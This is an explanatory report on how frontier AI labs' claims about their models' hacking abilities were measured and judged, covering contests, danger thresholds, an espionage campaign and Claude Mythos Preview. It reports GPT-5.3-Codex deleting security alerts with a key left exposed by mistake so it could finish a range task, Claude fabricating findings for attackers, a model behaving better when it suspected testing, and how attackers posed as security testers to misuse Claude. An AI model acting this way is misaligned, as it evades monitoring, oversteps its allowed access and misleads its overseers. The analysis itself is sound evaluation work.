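# Frontier AI labs' claims about their models' hacking ability, and how outsiders have judged them

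## Hacking contests, danger thresholds and the first claims, to October 2025

Large AI models can find security flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. Companies can use this skill to repair their software, and criminals can use it to break in. The companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier labs, include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Since 2025 all three have published claims that their models are getting better at hacking. A lab that announces an improvement is both advertising its product and warning about it, which makes the claims awkward to judge. The labs also build the models, run most of the tests and choose which results to publish. The security practitioners, journalists and independent testers who respond usually see less of the evidence.

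Up to October 2025, evidence of the models' hacking ability came mostly from contests and practice systems. OpenAI's warning that its upcoming models might be capable of dangerous hacking came later, in December.

### What the tests measure

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could misuse. Vulnerability discovery means finding such a flaw, and it may produce only an input that makes a program crash. Exploit development is the separate task of turning a known flaw into a working attack, such as one that steals data or takes control of a machine. Many crashes never become working attacks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the technical report on a model released in September 2025, describes 197 crashes that Claude had found in various applications. Claude sorted them by severity and picked out six as strong candidates for further work. A zero-day is a flaw that the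 software's makers do not know about and that has no fix.

A capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, tests these skills on a small scale. The organisers build a small system with a deliberate weakness and hide a secret string of text, the flag, behind it. Submitting the flag proves that a contestant broke in. In the usual format, called Jeopardy, teams work through a board of separate puzzles, such as an insecure website, a badly designed cipher or a program to analyse without its source code. *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (Debono, 2026) describes another format, attack-defence, in which each team runs a copy of the same flawed service, steals flags from the other teams and repairs its own copy.

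A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker must complete a chain of steps. Anthropic used ranges developed with Carnegie Mellon University, each with 25 to 50 machines. Claude had to get in, find its way around and steal particular assets. A model that is good at puzzles can still be bad at this, because it has to narrow the problem down itself and keep track of what it has already tried.

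### The labs' danger thresholds

By autumn 2025, two of the three labs had written down how good at hacking a model would have to be to require stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems built and maintained to resist attack) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

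OpenAI may release a model rated High once it has strong safeguards against misuse and controls that protect the model itself. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be good enough. The harm OpenAI has in mind is thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A contest result can't directly show whether a model has reached either level, because a CTF puzzle is not a hardened target and words like "reasonably" and "many" leave much to judgment. An internal group of OpenAI's leaders makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects.

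Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses different terms. A Critical Capability Level, or CCL, is a level of ability at which a model could, without safeguards, raise the risk of severe harm. The CCL for hacking is called "Cyber uplift level 1", where uplift means how much a model reduces the cost or skill that an attack requires. It covers a model that helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google also sets a lower alert threshold on its early-warning tests. A model that passes this threshold is still below the CCL, but close enough that it, or a successor, might reach the CCL before the next full assessment.

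Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for automating AI research. The policy put "Cyber Operations" on a separate list of abilities that needed investigation, with the threshold to follow in a later version. The system card for Sonnet 4.5 confirms this. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the policy stood until a rewrite in February 2026. So when Anthropic made its first strong claims about hacking, its policy did not require it to do anything in response to a hacking test score alone.

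### Counting repeated tries

Labs often let a model attempt each task several times and count the task as solved if any attempt works. The resulting score is pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

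1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 10% and k at 12, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%, so a model that fails nine attempts in ten can still score fairly well when it gets twelve.

Anthropic (2025) made a decent argument for scoring this way in *Building AI for cyber defenders*, a post that accompanied the release of Sonnet 4.5. It said that many tries better reflect a motivated attacker, who can keep going and needs to succeed only once. The argument is weaker where failure has consequences. Unlike a wrong answer in a CTF, which matters little, a failed attempt on a real network may set off an alarm.

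The formula also gives the wrong answer when applied to an average over many tasks, as Anthropic's own figures show. On CyberGym, a benchmark built from real open-source software, Sonnet 4.5 found new flaws in 5% of projects with a single try and in over 33% with thirty. If every project had offered the same independent 5% chance, thirty tries should have found flaws in about 79% of them. The shortfall means that some projects were much easier than others. In a hypothetical case where a third of the projects had a 15% chance per try and the rest had none, the average for one try would still be 5%. Thirty tries would then find flaws in almost exactly a third of the projects, and more tries would add almost nothing.

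The same thing happened when Claude only had to reproduce known flaws from descriptions. It reproduced 28.9% of them in one try and 66.7% in thirty, but if every flaw had been equally likely to be reproduced on each try, thirty tries would have been enough for nearly all of them. Thirty tries cost only about $45 by Anthropic's estimate, but the extra tries mostly helped with flaws that were already within Claude's ability.

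### Claude enters seven contests

Anthropic had already reported "significant progress" before Sonnet 4.5. *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (July 2025) described models that, in tests on practice systems, carried out multi-step attacks where their predecessors had failed, though they still lost track of long plans when they met unexpected obstacles. To compare Claude with people, Anthropic had also been quietly entering it in competitions meant mainly for humans. The company published the results that summer.

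| Contest, 2025 | Kind of event | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, qualifier (February) | Students defend a network against live attackers for 8 hours | 10th of 28 teams |
| PicoCTF (March) | CTF aimed at high-school students | 297th of 10,460 teams; 32 of 41 challenges |
| HackTheBox AI vs Human CTF (March) | AI agents against an open human field | 30th of 161 teams, 4th of 8 AI teams; 19 of 20 challenges |
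| Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, regional (March) | The same kind of defence, over 16 hours | 6th of 9 teams |
| PlaidCTF (April) | Expert CTF | No challenge solved |
| DEF CON CTF Qualifier (April) | Expert CTF | No challenge solved |
| Airbnb (June) | Invitation-only CTF for technology companies | 39th of about 180 teams; 15 of 30 challenges |

Anthropic said that Claude often placed in the top quarter but lagged behind the best humans on the toughest challenges. Claude placed in the top quarter three times out of seven. Its highest ranking, in the top 3% at PicoCTF, counts all 10,460 teams, but only 6,533 of them solved anything, and Claude was in the top 5% of those. The size of the HackTheBox field is even less certain. Anthropic gives 161 teams in all, while *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives 403 human teams.

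Claude's strength was speed. It solved 13 of the Airbnb challenges within an hour, which put it in fourth place, but only two more over the next two days. This fits its uneven odds on CyberGym fairly well, in that it solved the easy puzzles quickly and extra time helped little with the others. At HackTheBox, the researcher in charge was moving house and started Claude 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculated that with a punctual start Claude would have placed 22nd overall and first among the AI teams. However, several copies of Claude were working in parallel, an advantage that a human team cannot easily match.

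Anthropic was fairly open about the rest. In the defence qualifier, the attackers went easier on Claude than on the students, and in the regional final Claude did not have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras. About 70% of the human teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing. Some of Claude's failures were ones no person would have had. One server showed every visitor an animated aquarium made of text characters, which filled Claude's working memory until it lost track of its attempt to log in. During the qualifier, Claude eventually drifted from its work into something like philosophical musing.

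Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers*, an exclusive preview of the same experiment from August 2025, described Claude as outperforming "nearly all of its human competitors in basic hacking competitions", and AI agents across the industry as close to expert level. The claim about Claude depends on the word "basic", since it is true of PicoCTF but false of the regional defence contest, where five of the eight other teams beat Claude. Axios reported the fish and the one HackTheBox challenge that stopped every AI team, but it left out the two contests in which Claude scored nothing and understated the late start as "a few minutes".

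*Hacker, bodyguard, target* (Goldman, 2025), published in *Fortune*, gave a balanced account of the experiment in a single paragraph, reporting that Claude sometimes matched elite teams for speed on simple challenges but "lagged badly on the hardest problems". Someone who read only Axios would have believed that Claude was close to winning the expert contests, although in April it had solved none of their puzzles.

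### The "inflection point"

Anthropic made a bolder claim at the end of September. It wrote that AI had reached "an inflection point" in its impact on cybersecurity, and that models had become useful for security work in practice as well as in theory. The company offered four kinds of evidence.

One was Cybench, a benchmark of puzzles from past CTFs. With ten tries per puzzle, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5%, against 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7, which had come out in February. Sonnet 4.5 also did better with one try than Opus 4.1, released two months earlier, did with ten. Anthropic used only 37 of the benchmark's 40 puzzles because it could not get the other three to run. The puzzles are also old and public, so the models may have seen the answers in training, a problem Anthropic had praised live contests for avoiding.

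The CyberGym results are harder to interpret. The 5% rate for finding new flaws in one try compares with about 2% for Sonnet 4 on the benchmark's public leaderboard. But this test counts a flaw as "new" if an input crashes a program even after its makers have fixed the flaw described in the task, whether or not the crash is exploitable. Anthropic also reported in the system card that, with thirty tries, the rate of such finds had fallen from one generation of models to the next. It says newer models are better at going straight to the flaw described and so find fewer others by accident. That is plausible, but the decline means that the figure of over 33%, which the post presents as a sign of growing ability, is not evidence of improvement over earlier models.

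The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was stronger evidence of practical use. Teams built automated systems around language models, including Claude, and ran them on millions of lines of code. In the final, according to DARPA, the systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, and patched 68% of those they found. Every team also found a real flaw that nobody had planted. These results reflect whole systems that specialist teams had refined over two years, so they are weak evidence of what a model can do for someone without such a team.

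Finally, Anthropic had caught a criminal misusing Claude for a large extortion scheme of a kind that would once have needed a whole team, and had countered espionage attempts by a group that looked like a Chinese state operation. These cases show that attackers found the model worth using, but only Anthropic could see the attackers' accounts.

In the same post, the company conceded that many of Claude's skills were "nascent" and did not yet match those of security professionals. The system card reports results on 23 private challenges that Anthropic had developed with the security firm Irregular to be harder than public ones. Sonnet 4.5 did better on them than its predecessors but still scored close to zero at expert level. On five of the cyber ranges, neither it nor any earlier model captured a critical asset, which Anthropic called a "critical gap" in the ability to run attacks with little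 human help. Anthropic concluded that current models could not yet substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic attacks.

Both documents can be right if "inflection point" is a claim about the speed of improvement. Sonnet 4.5 was mediocre at hacking by professional standards but far better than the model from seven months earlier, partly because Anthropic had assigned researchers to train it to find and patch flaws. The phrase was defensible as a forecast, but it was a generous description of what Claude could do that September.

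Outside judgments at the time were mostly less enthusiastic than the post. Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* found real gains in nearly every category, but the model failed most hard challenges and would give "only limited help to a moderately skilled cyberoffensive operator". It sometimes listed several approaches, including correct ones, without trying them. Irregular was Anthropic's partner in the tests, which if anything gives its restrained assessment more weight. *How to Respond to Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 AI Model Launch*, by Batchu, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) at the consultancy Gartner, called the model as a whole an incremental improvement, not a breakthrough.

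In the trade press, CyberScoop's *Anthropic touts safety, security improvements in Claude Sonnet 4.5* quoted the "critical gap", a qualification that the word "inflection" tends to obscure. It also reported that during safety tests the model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested, and then behaved unusually well. This casts doubt on measurements of how Claude behaves, but less on its hacking scores, because those tests called for its best effort.

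The most favourable practitioners were customers whom Anthropic itself quoted. HackerOne, which runs rewards programmes for people who report flaws, said the model had cut by 44% the time its software agents took to process a report. The security writer Bruce Schneier, who had no product to promote, later wrote in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that the models were improving "faster than I expected", and he predicted a major shift of power in the field.

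### What became of the contests

By 2026, hacking contests were no longer a reliable yardstick. Kearns and colleagues describe a clean break that year in the six years of records held by PicoCTF's organisers at Carnegie Mellon. The top fifty teams all solved every challenge, so only their finishing times separated them. The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell from around 40 minutes to five. The organisers could not see which tools each team used, but they regard AI as the most plausible main cause. *The Death of the CTF* (2026) also reports that solve times have fallen since language models arrived, by between 27% and 67% at four levels of difficulty.

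*CTFs in the AI Era* (Include Security, 2026) gives a first-hand account of the BSidesSF contest. Sixteen teams solved every challenge, whereas only one had come close a year earlier, and the top ten had automated the whole process. The author, who had come fifth playing alone in 2025, estimated that the same effort without AI would now have finished about 75th. Almost half the players in the room at BSidesSF in 2025 already had ChatGPT open, so the "human" teams that Claude competed against in Anthropic's experiment that spring may have used AI too.

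*The CTF scene is dead* (2026), by a player whose international team had regularly finished in the top ten, argues that open online contests now measure how well a team can orchestrate AI agents and how much it can spend on them. Defenders of the format point to elite finals where AI still fails. The player replies that people reach those finals through easier qualifiers, and if agents take over the qualifiers, fewer able humans will get through. PlaidCTF, where Claude had scored nothing in April 2025, was no longer running.

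Organisers have tried several remedies. UMassCTF created an *"Old Fashioned" Division* (2026) for teams that prefer not to use agents. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* explains why it preferred an outright ban. The security firm OtterSec put up $100,000 for new formats. Debono, who announced the fund, blames the all-or-nothing scoring of Jeopardy puzzles, because once AI can solve nearly all of them, the remaining differences between teams depend on luck and budget.

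Some of the data suggest that calling the CTF format dead is an exaggeration. In November 2025, Hack The Box, the company behind the AI vs Human contest, gave AI-assisted and human-only teams the same 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that the AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams across the whole field, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The only team to solve all 36 was human-only, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Include Security likewise found that the hardest contests still could not be fully automated in early 2026, and it considered any CTF very different from professional testing. A CTF player works on a small program and knows at once whether the flag is right. A professional may face millions of lines of code, has to decide whether an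 apparent flaw matters to the client, and can do real damage by going outside the agreed limits.

The most useful evidence for judging the labs' claims may be an experiment that the research institute RAND ran twice. In the original study, people with the chatbots of August 2025 and eight hours to work almost never solved the harder CTF challenges, and AI gave them no statistically significant help. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports the second experiment, which gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using models from early 2026. Claude Code solved each in under an hour, from simple instructions that took no security knowledge to write, and the whole set cost less than $20. Since CTFs and undefended ranges would soon no longer distinguish strong models, Sperisen and colleagues called for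 tests with live defenders who can notice an attack and fight back. Such tests cost far more to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

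## The espionage report and the capability warnings, November 2025 to February 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which gave evidence of how a model performs when real attackers use it, something contests and practice systems cannot show. The company had detected the operation in mid-September and attributed it, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". It believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

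### What the 80 to 90% counts

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical work". The human attackers chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. Anthropic derived the figure from the pace, volume and pattern of activity in the attackers' accounts, so it is closer to a count of operations than a measure of skill.

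Anthropic's figure does not seem to measure time either. In one example from the report, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. The person therefore accounts for about 3 or 4% of the time spent on that step, well below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. Neither percentage measures how much depended on the human decisions.

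In a shorter web summary, Anthropic wrote that AI had performed 80 to 90% "of the campaign", with perhaps four to six critical human decisions per campaign. Leaving out the word "tactical" makes this a larger claim, because a campaign also includes building the software that directs Claude. A day later the company corrected a different number in the summary, which had overstated Claude's speed by a factor of hundreds. The summary had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second, but Claude had made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second.

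Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Claude claimed to hold passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That much checking is hard to reconcile with the phrase "without substantial human intervention".

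### The critics, and Anthropic's reply

Security practitioners complained mainly about missing evidence. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which reports on attacks normally list. These are traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. The Stack, a technology news site, collected reactions from a consultant who goes by Kostas T, who summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value", and from djnn, a specialist in offensive security, who objected that little of it was verifiable. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get open-source models regulated. In ACS, the Australian Computer Society's publication, the analyst Jeremy Kirk accepted that AI would help attackers work at greater scale, but wanted to hear from one of the 30 targets.

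Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That fairly answers the charge that defenders got nothing, at least for defenders with those agreements. It does little to support the 80 to 90% figure, which rests on Claude's logs, not on traces in the victims' networks. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had really sped up, where the model had hallucinated and how often people had stepped in.

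Klein conceded that the campaign was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Klein said that people had built the framework that ran the operation, which was the hardest part, and that a person reviewed Claude's results before the next stage began. Klein argued that the campaign was still worrying because it would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. If one operator did replace such a team, the saving in labour would be about as large as the 80 to 90% figure suggests, but Klein did not explain the basis for the estimate of ten.

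Outside academics were divided in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen found the 90% figure hard to accept and thought existing scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the story plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and NYU, called the attacks themselves trivial and said the frightening part was that AI had largely orchestrated them.

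The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. According to ACS, he also tried to replicate the attack and concluded that it was no cause for panic. Anthropic agreed that the tools were overwhelmingly open-source, but saw this as a reason for concern because other groups could copy the method. The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what limits attackers. The campaign changed little if attackers mainly lack new techniques, but it may have mattered a lot if they mainly lack skilled people's time.

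Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, raised a different doubt in remarks to Ars Technica, which TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* repeated. Tentler refused to believe that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". Anthropic's account answers part of this. The operators had posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests, and had given Claude tasks that looked innocent one at a time. Nor did they get especially good service, since Claude invented results for them too and most of the intrusions failed. The low success rate is itself ambiguous, because nobody has said how many of the 30 targets a human team would have breached. (CyberScoop's opening sentence, which has the group breaching at least 30 organisations, is wrong.)

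The attribution to China is also hard to check. The BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* noted that Anthropic had not explained the attribution, and the Chinese embassy in the US denied involvement. Klein later said, among other reasons, that the hackers' infrastructure overlapped with that of earlier Chinese groups, and that they kept office hours, took weekends off, and paused on a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would choose an American service whose operator could watch them, and suspected they had wanted to be seen.

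Later evidence supports the general pattern, though not this particular campaign. Morris writes in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that Google reported in September 2026 that China-linked hackers were using agents to automate large parts of their intrusions and could finish some campaigns in under six hours. Some were also installing open-source models on the cloud networks they had broken into, where no AI company could see them. This is roughly what Saade would have expected from a group that wanted to stay hidden.

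### Gemini 3 Pro: 11 of 12, then 0 of 13

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), also from November, sets out the company's method for estimating how much cheaper a model could make a serious attack.

Google's researchers began with more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage, worms and attacks on critical infrastructure. They divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. One or two experts per case then estimated what each phase had cost and what proportion of it AI could foreseeably automate. A simple way to combine such estimates is to call the cost of phase i cᵢ and the share that AI takes over aᵢ. If the AI's own work costs almost nothing, the fraction of the total cost that the attacker saves is

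(a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + a₇c₇) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₇).

Fully automating a phase that makes up 5% of an attack's cost saves only 5%, while automating half of a phase that makes up 60% saves 30%. So a model can be very good at one part of hacking and still do little to reduce the cost of an attack.

To estimate what Gemini could automate, Google used 50 challenges covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. It focused on the 12 hardest, which it set at the level of an experienced professional. Each tests a single bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. On two of the 11, it found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that the shortcuts made the tasks only slightly easier, and counted both as solved as a precaution.

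Some of the rise from 6 to 11 between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro probably comes from differences in how Google tested them. Gemini 3 Pro had a longer limit on each attempt and extra tools, including web search. Google scored the best of 10 to 200 attempts, depending on the model and the task. It wrote that its newer tests benefited from more attempts, but Gemini 3 Pro had 75, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 200.

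Google had expected the challenges to become too easy, so it commissioned 13 harder ones that simulate whole attacks. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold for hacking, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had, but had not reached the Critical Capability Level. External testers, whom Google did not name, likewise found the model faster than people at some well-defined tasks and weaker on hard ones.

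The same level of skill could produce both of these scores. One of Google's examples of a whole attack has four stages: reconnaissance, exploiting a flaw, mapping the network and exploiting a second flaw. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting through any one stage and gets 75 independent attempts at each challenge. It will almost certainly solve a one-stage puzzle at least once, since 1 − 0.9^75 is about 99.96%. On a four-stage attack, its chance per attempt is 0.1^4, or one in ten thousand, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 75 attempts is only about 0.7%. A real attack is harder in one respect, because nobody tells the model which stage comes next, although a model can sometimes retry a failed stage within the same attempt.

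By the same arithmetic, a score of zero can hide progress on individual stages, because only a completed attack counts. If the chance of passing each stage rose from 10% to 50%, the chance of completing the four-stage attack at least once in 75 attempts would rise from 0.7% to about 99%. Google could support its finding that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CCL in November, but a score of 0 of 13 was little evidence of how long its successors would stay there.

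### OpenAI's December warning

On 10 December OpenAI published *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), which reported that scores on CTF challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised for programming, in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and was therefore "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" of hacking ability. This describes OpenAI's preparations and does not say when a model would reach High, or whether the next one would. The Axios headline *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* is firmer than the post. OpenAI had already written in November that it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future".

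That earlier statement appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), which also explains how OpenAI measured the 76%. The puzzles were professional-level and came from past public contests. OpenAI ran the model 16 times on each and reported pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 tries, not the success rate on a single try. The increase is measured from GPT-5. XBOW (2025), a company that makes an AI tool for finding vulnerabilities, had pointed out in August that GPT-5 scored slightly below its predecessor, o3, on OpenAI's CTFs. Measured from o3, which dates from April, the increase would be somewhat smaller and would have taken seven months.

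Irregular tested the same two models and found no improvement. GPT-5 had solved 29 of Irregular's 41 challenges, including one of the six hard ones. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 26 and none of the hard ones. Irregular again expected the model to give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

The discrepancy is most likely due to how long the model could work on each task. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first OpenAI model trained to keep working after it had filled its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. OpenAI let it use up to ten windows per task and named this as a main cause of the higher scores. Irregular had access to the feature but too little time to experiment with it. On OpenAI's cyber ranges, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also passed all four of the scenarios used to compare it with GPT-5, which had failed them all. So the improvement was probably real, but it depended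 on letting the model work for a long time.

Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the model's ability to work for extended periods had prompted the warning, because it made brute-force attacks more practical. He added that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily." According to the system card, OpenAI's ranges had no defenders who might interrupt the model and less of the clutter of a real network. Success there therefore could not show whether a model would succeed against a hardened target or be caught.

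Matin's remark is less reassuring if many networks are poorly defended. Jon Abbott, who runs the security company ThreatAware, took the warning as a reason to concentrate on basic protections, in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. A month earlier, the security professional Daniel Card had responded to Anthropic's report by complaining that most organisations still get these basics wrong, with weak passwords, unpatched servers and unsafe backups. An attack that a competent defender would notice is still dangerous to such organisations.

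### The first model treated as High

Eight days after the warning, OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex and rated it below High. In the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the company said the model was stronger than its predecessors but not consistent enough for a High rating, because even occasional mistakes can expose a large operation. Its cyber range results were uneven. It solved 8 of 11 scenarios, one fewer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and solved one of the eight by a route OpenAI had not intended.

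GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February 2026. It was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests: the professional CTFs, the cyber ranges and CVE-Bench, a public benchmark in which a model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) still said the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High, and was treating it as High as a precaution because it could not rule the possibility out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful, announcing on X that this was the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

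The test results support the more careful wording. On the CTFs, GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI used to measure consistency, it scored 90% to GPT-5.2-Codex's 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102, which could easily be chance. The clear improvement was on the ranges, where one success in 16 trials counts as a pass. Irregular's tests gave different results.

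| Test | GPT-5.2-Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber ranges, scenarios solved | 7 of 11 | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular: attacks on simulated networks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |
| OpenAI's classification | Below High | Below High | Treated as High |

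OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2-Thinking, the general-purpose model, below High, but it did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in all three of Irregular's categories. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex through OpenAI's own programming tool and used different software for the comparison, so small differences mean little. Still, the results show no sudden jump in February. Scores for evasion, the skill that matters most for Matin's claim about defended networks, hardly differed between the models.

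GPT-5.3-Codex also struggled to avoid detection on OpenAI's ranges. In one scenario, it triggered so many security alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key that OpenAI had left exposed by mistake, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI closed the gap, the model tried similar tricks and failed.

Irregular also tested the model on CyScenarioBench, a set of realistic multi-stage scenarios, and the model solved none. Gemini 3 Pro had shown much the same pattern in November, with strong results on the lab's established tests and zero on a harder test of complete operations. Google took the zero as confirmation that its model was below its threshold, while OpenAI treated its model as above its own threshold despite the zero. The companies' thresholds differ, and Google too has a category for models that it cannot rule out as having reached a threshold.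 Still, the two decisions show that a lab's classification depends on how it handles uncertainty as well as on what its model can do.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with the safeguards it requires for High models. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored its use and sent some risky requests to a less capable model. Logged-in users could use the advanced hacking abilities by default, but often had to verify their identity to keep using the riskier ones.

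## Claude Mythos Preview and the dispute over hype, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026, two months after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as a "leap" in finding and exploiting software flaws. The company wrote that within weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including at least one in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic expected other models to catch up soon and wanted to give the people who maintain important software a head start.

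Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In October 2026 it moved the project's members into a broader programme with three tiers of access for security professionals.

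*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), also published by Anthropic, provided the technical evidence. Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, though some of those successes may have used the same flaws, and the attacks ran in a JavaScript shell rather than a complete browser. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. The company said it had not trained the model specifically for these capabilities.

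### The "PR play" argument

The best-known sceptic was Bruce Schneier, who had been impressed by the models' progress earlier in the year. In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), posted six days after the announcement, he called it "very much a PR play by Anthropic" and said it had worked, with reporters repeating the company's talking points without questioning them. He thought OpenAI wanted some of the attention when it then announced that its own model was just as scary and would not be released to the general public either.

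The rest of the post is less dismissive than that phrase suggests. Schneier accepted that the new models write effective exploits without human help, combine several flaws into one attack and need less supporting software than before. He objected that Mythos Preview was not special, because a security company called AISLE had reproduced Anthropic's discoveries with older, cheaper, public models. He added that defenders have an advantage for now, because finding and fixing a flaw is easier than finding it and building an attack, but he expected that advantage to shrink. He thought the people who were panicking were right about the problem, even if the big change had come six months earlier or was still six months away.

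Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* argued that Anthropic wants large companies and governments as customers, that its reputation for caution is part of how it sells to them, and that OpenAI had marketed a model in much the same way in 2019. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* raised the possibility that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer the model to everyone.

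These motives are plausible, and the terms of Glasswing fit them fairly well, since participants who use up their free credits can continue as paying customers. But a company can profit from a true warning. The commercial argument is a good reason to want evidence from someone other than Anthropic, but we can't tell from it what that evidence would be. Not every independent observer shared the suspicion. The developer Simon Willison wrote on the day of the announcement that the restricted release "sounds necessary to me" (Willison, 2026).

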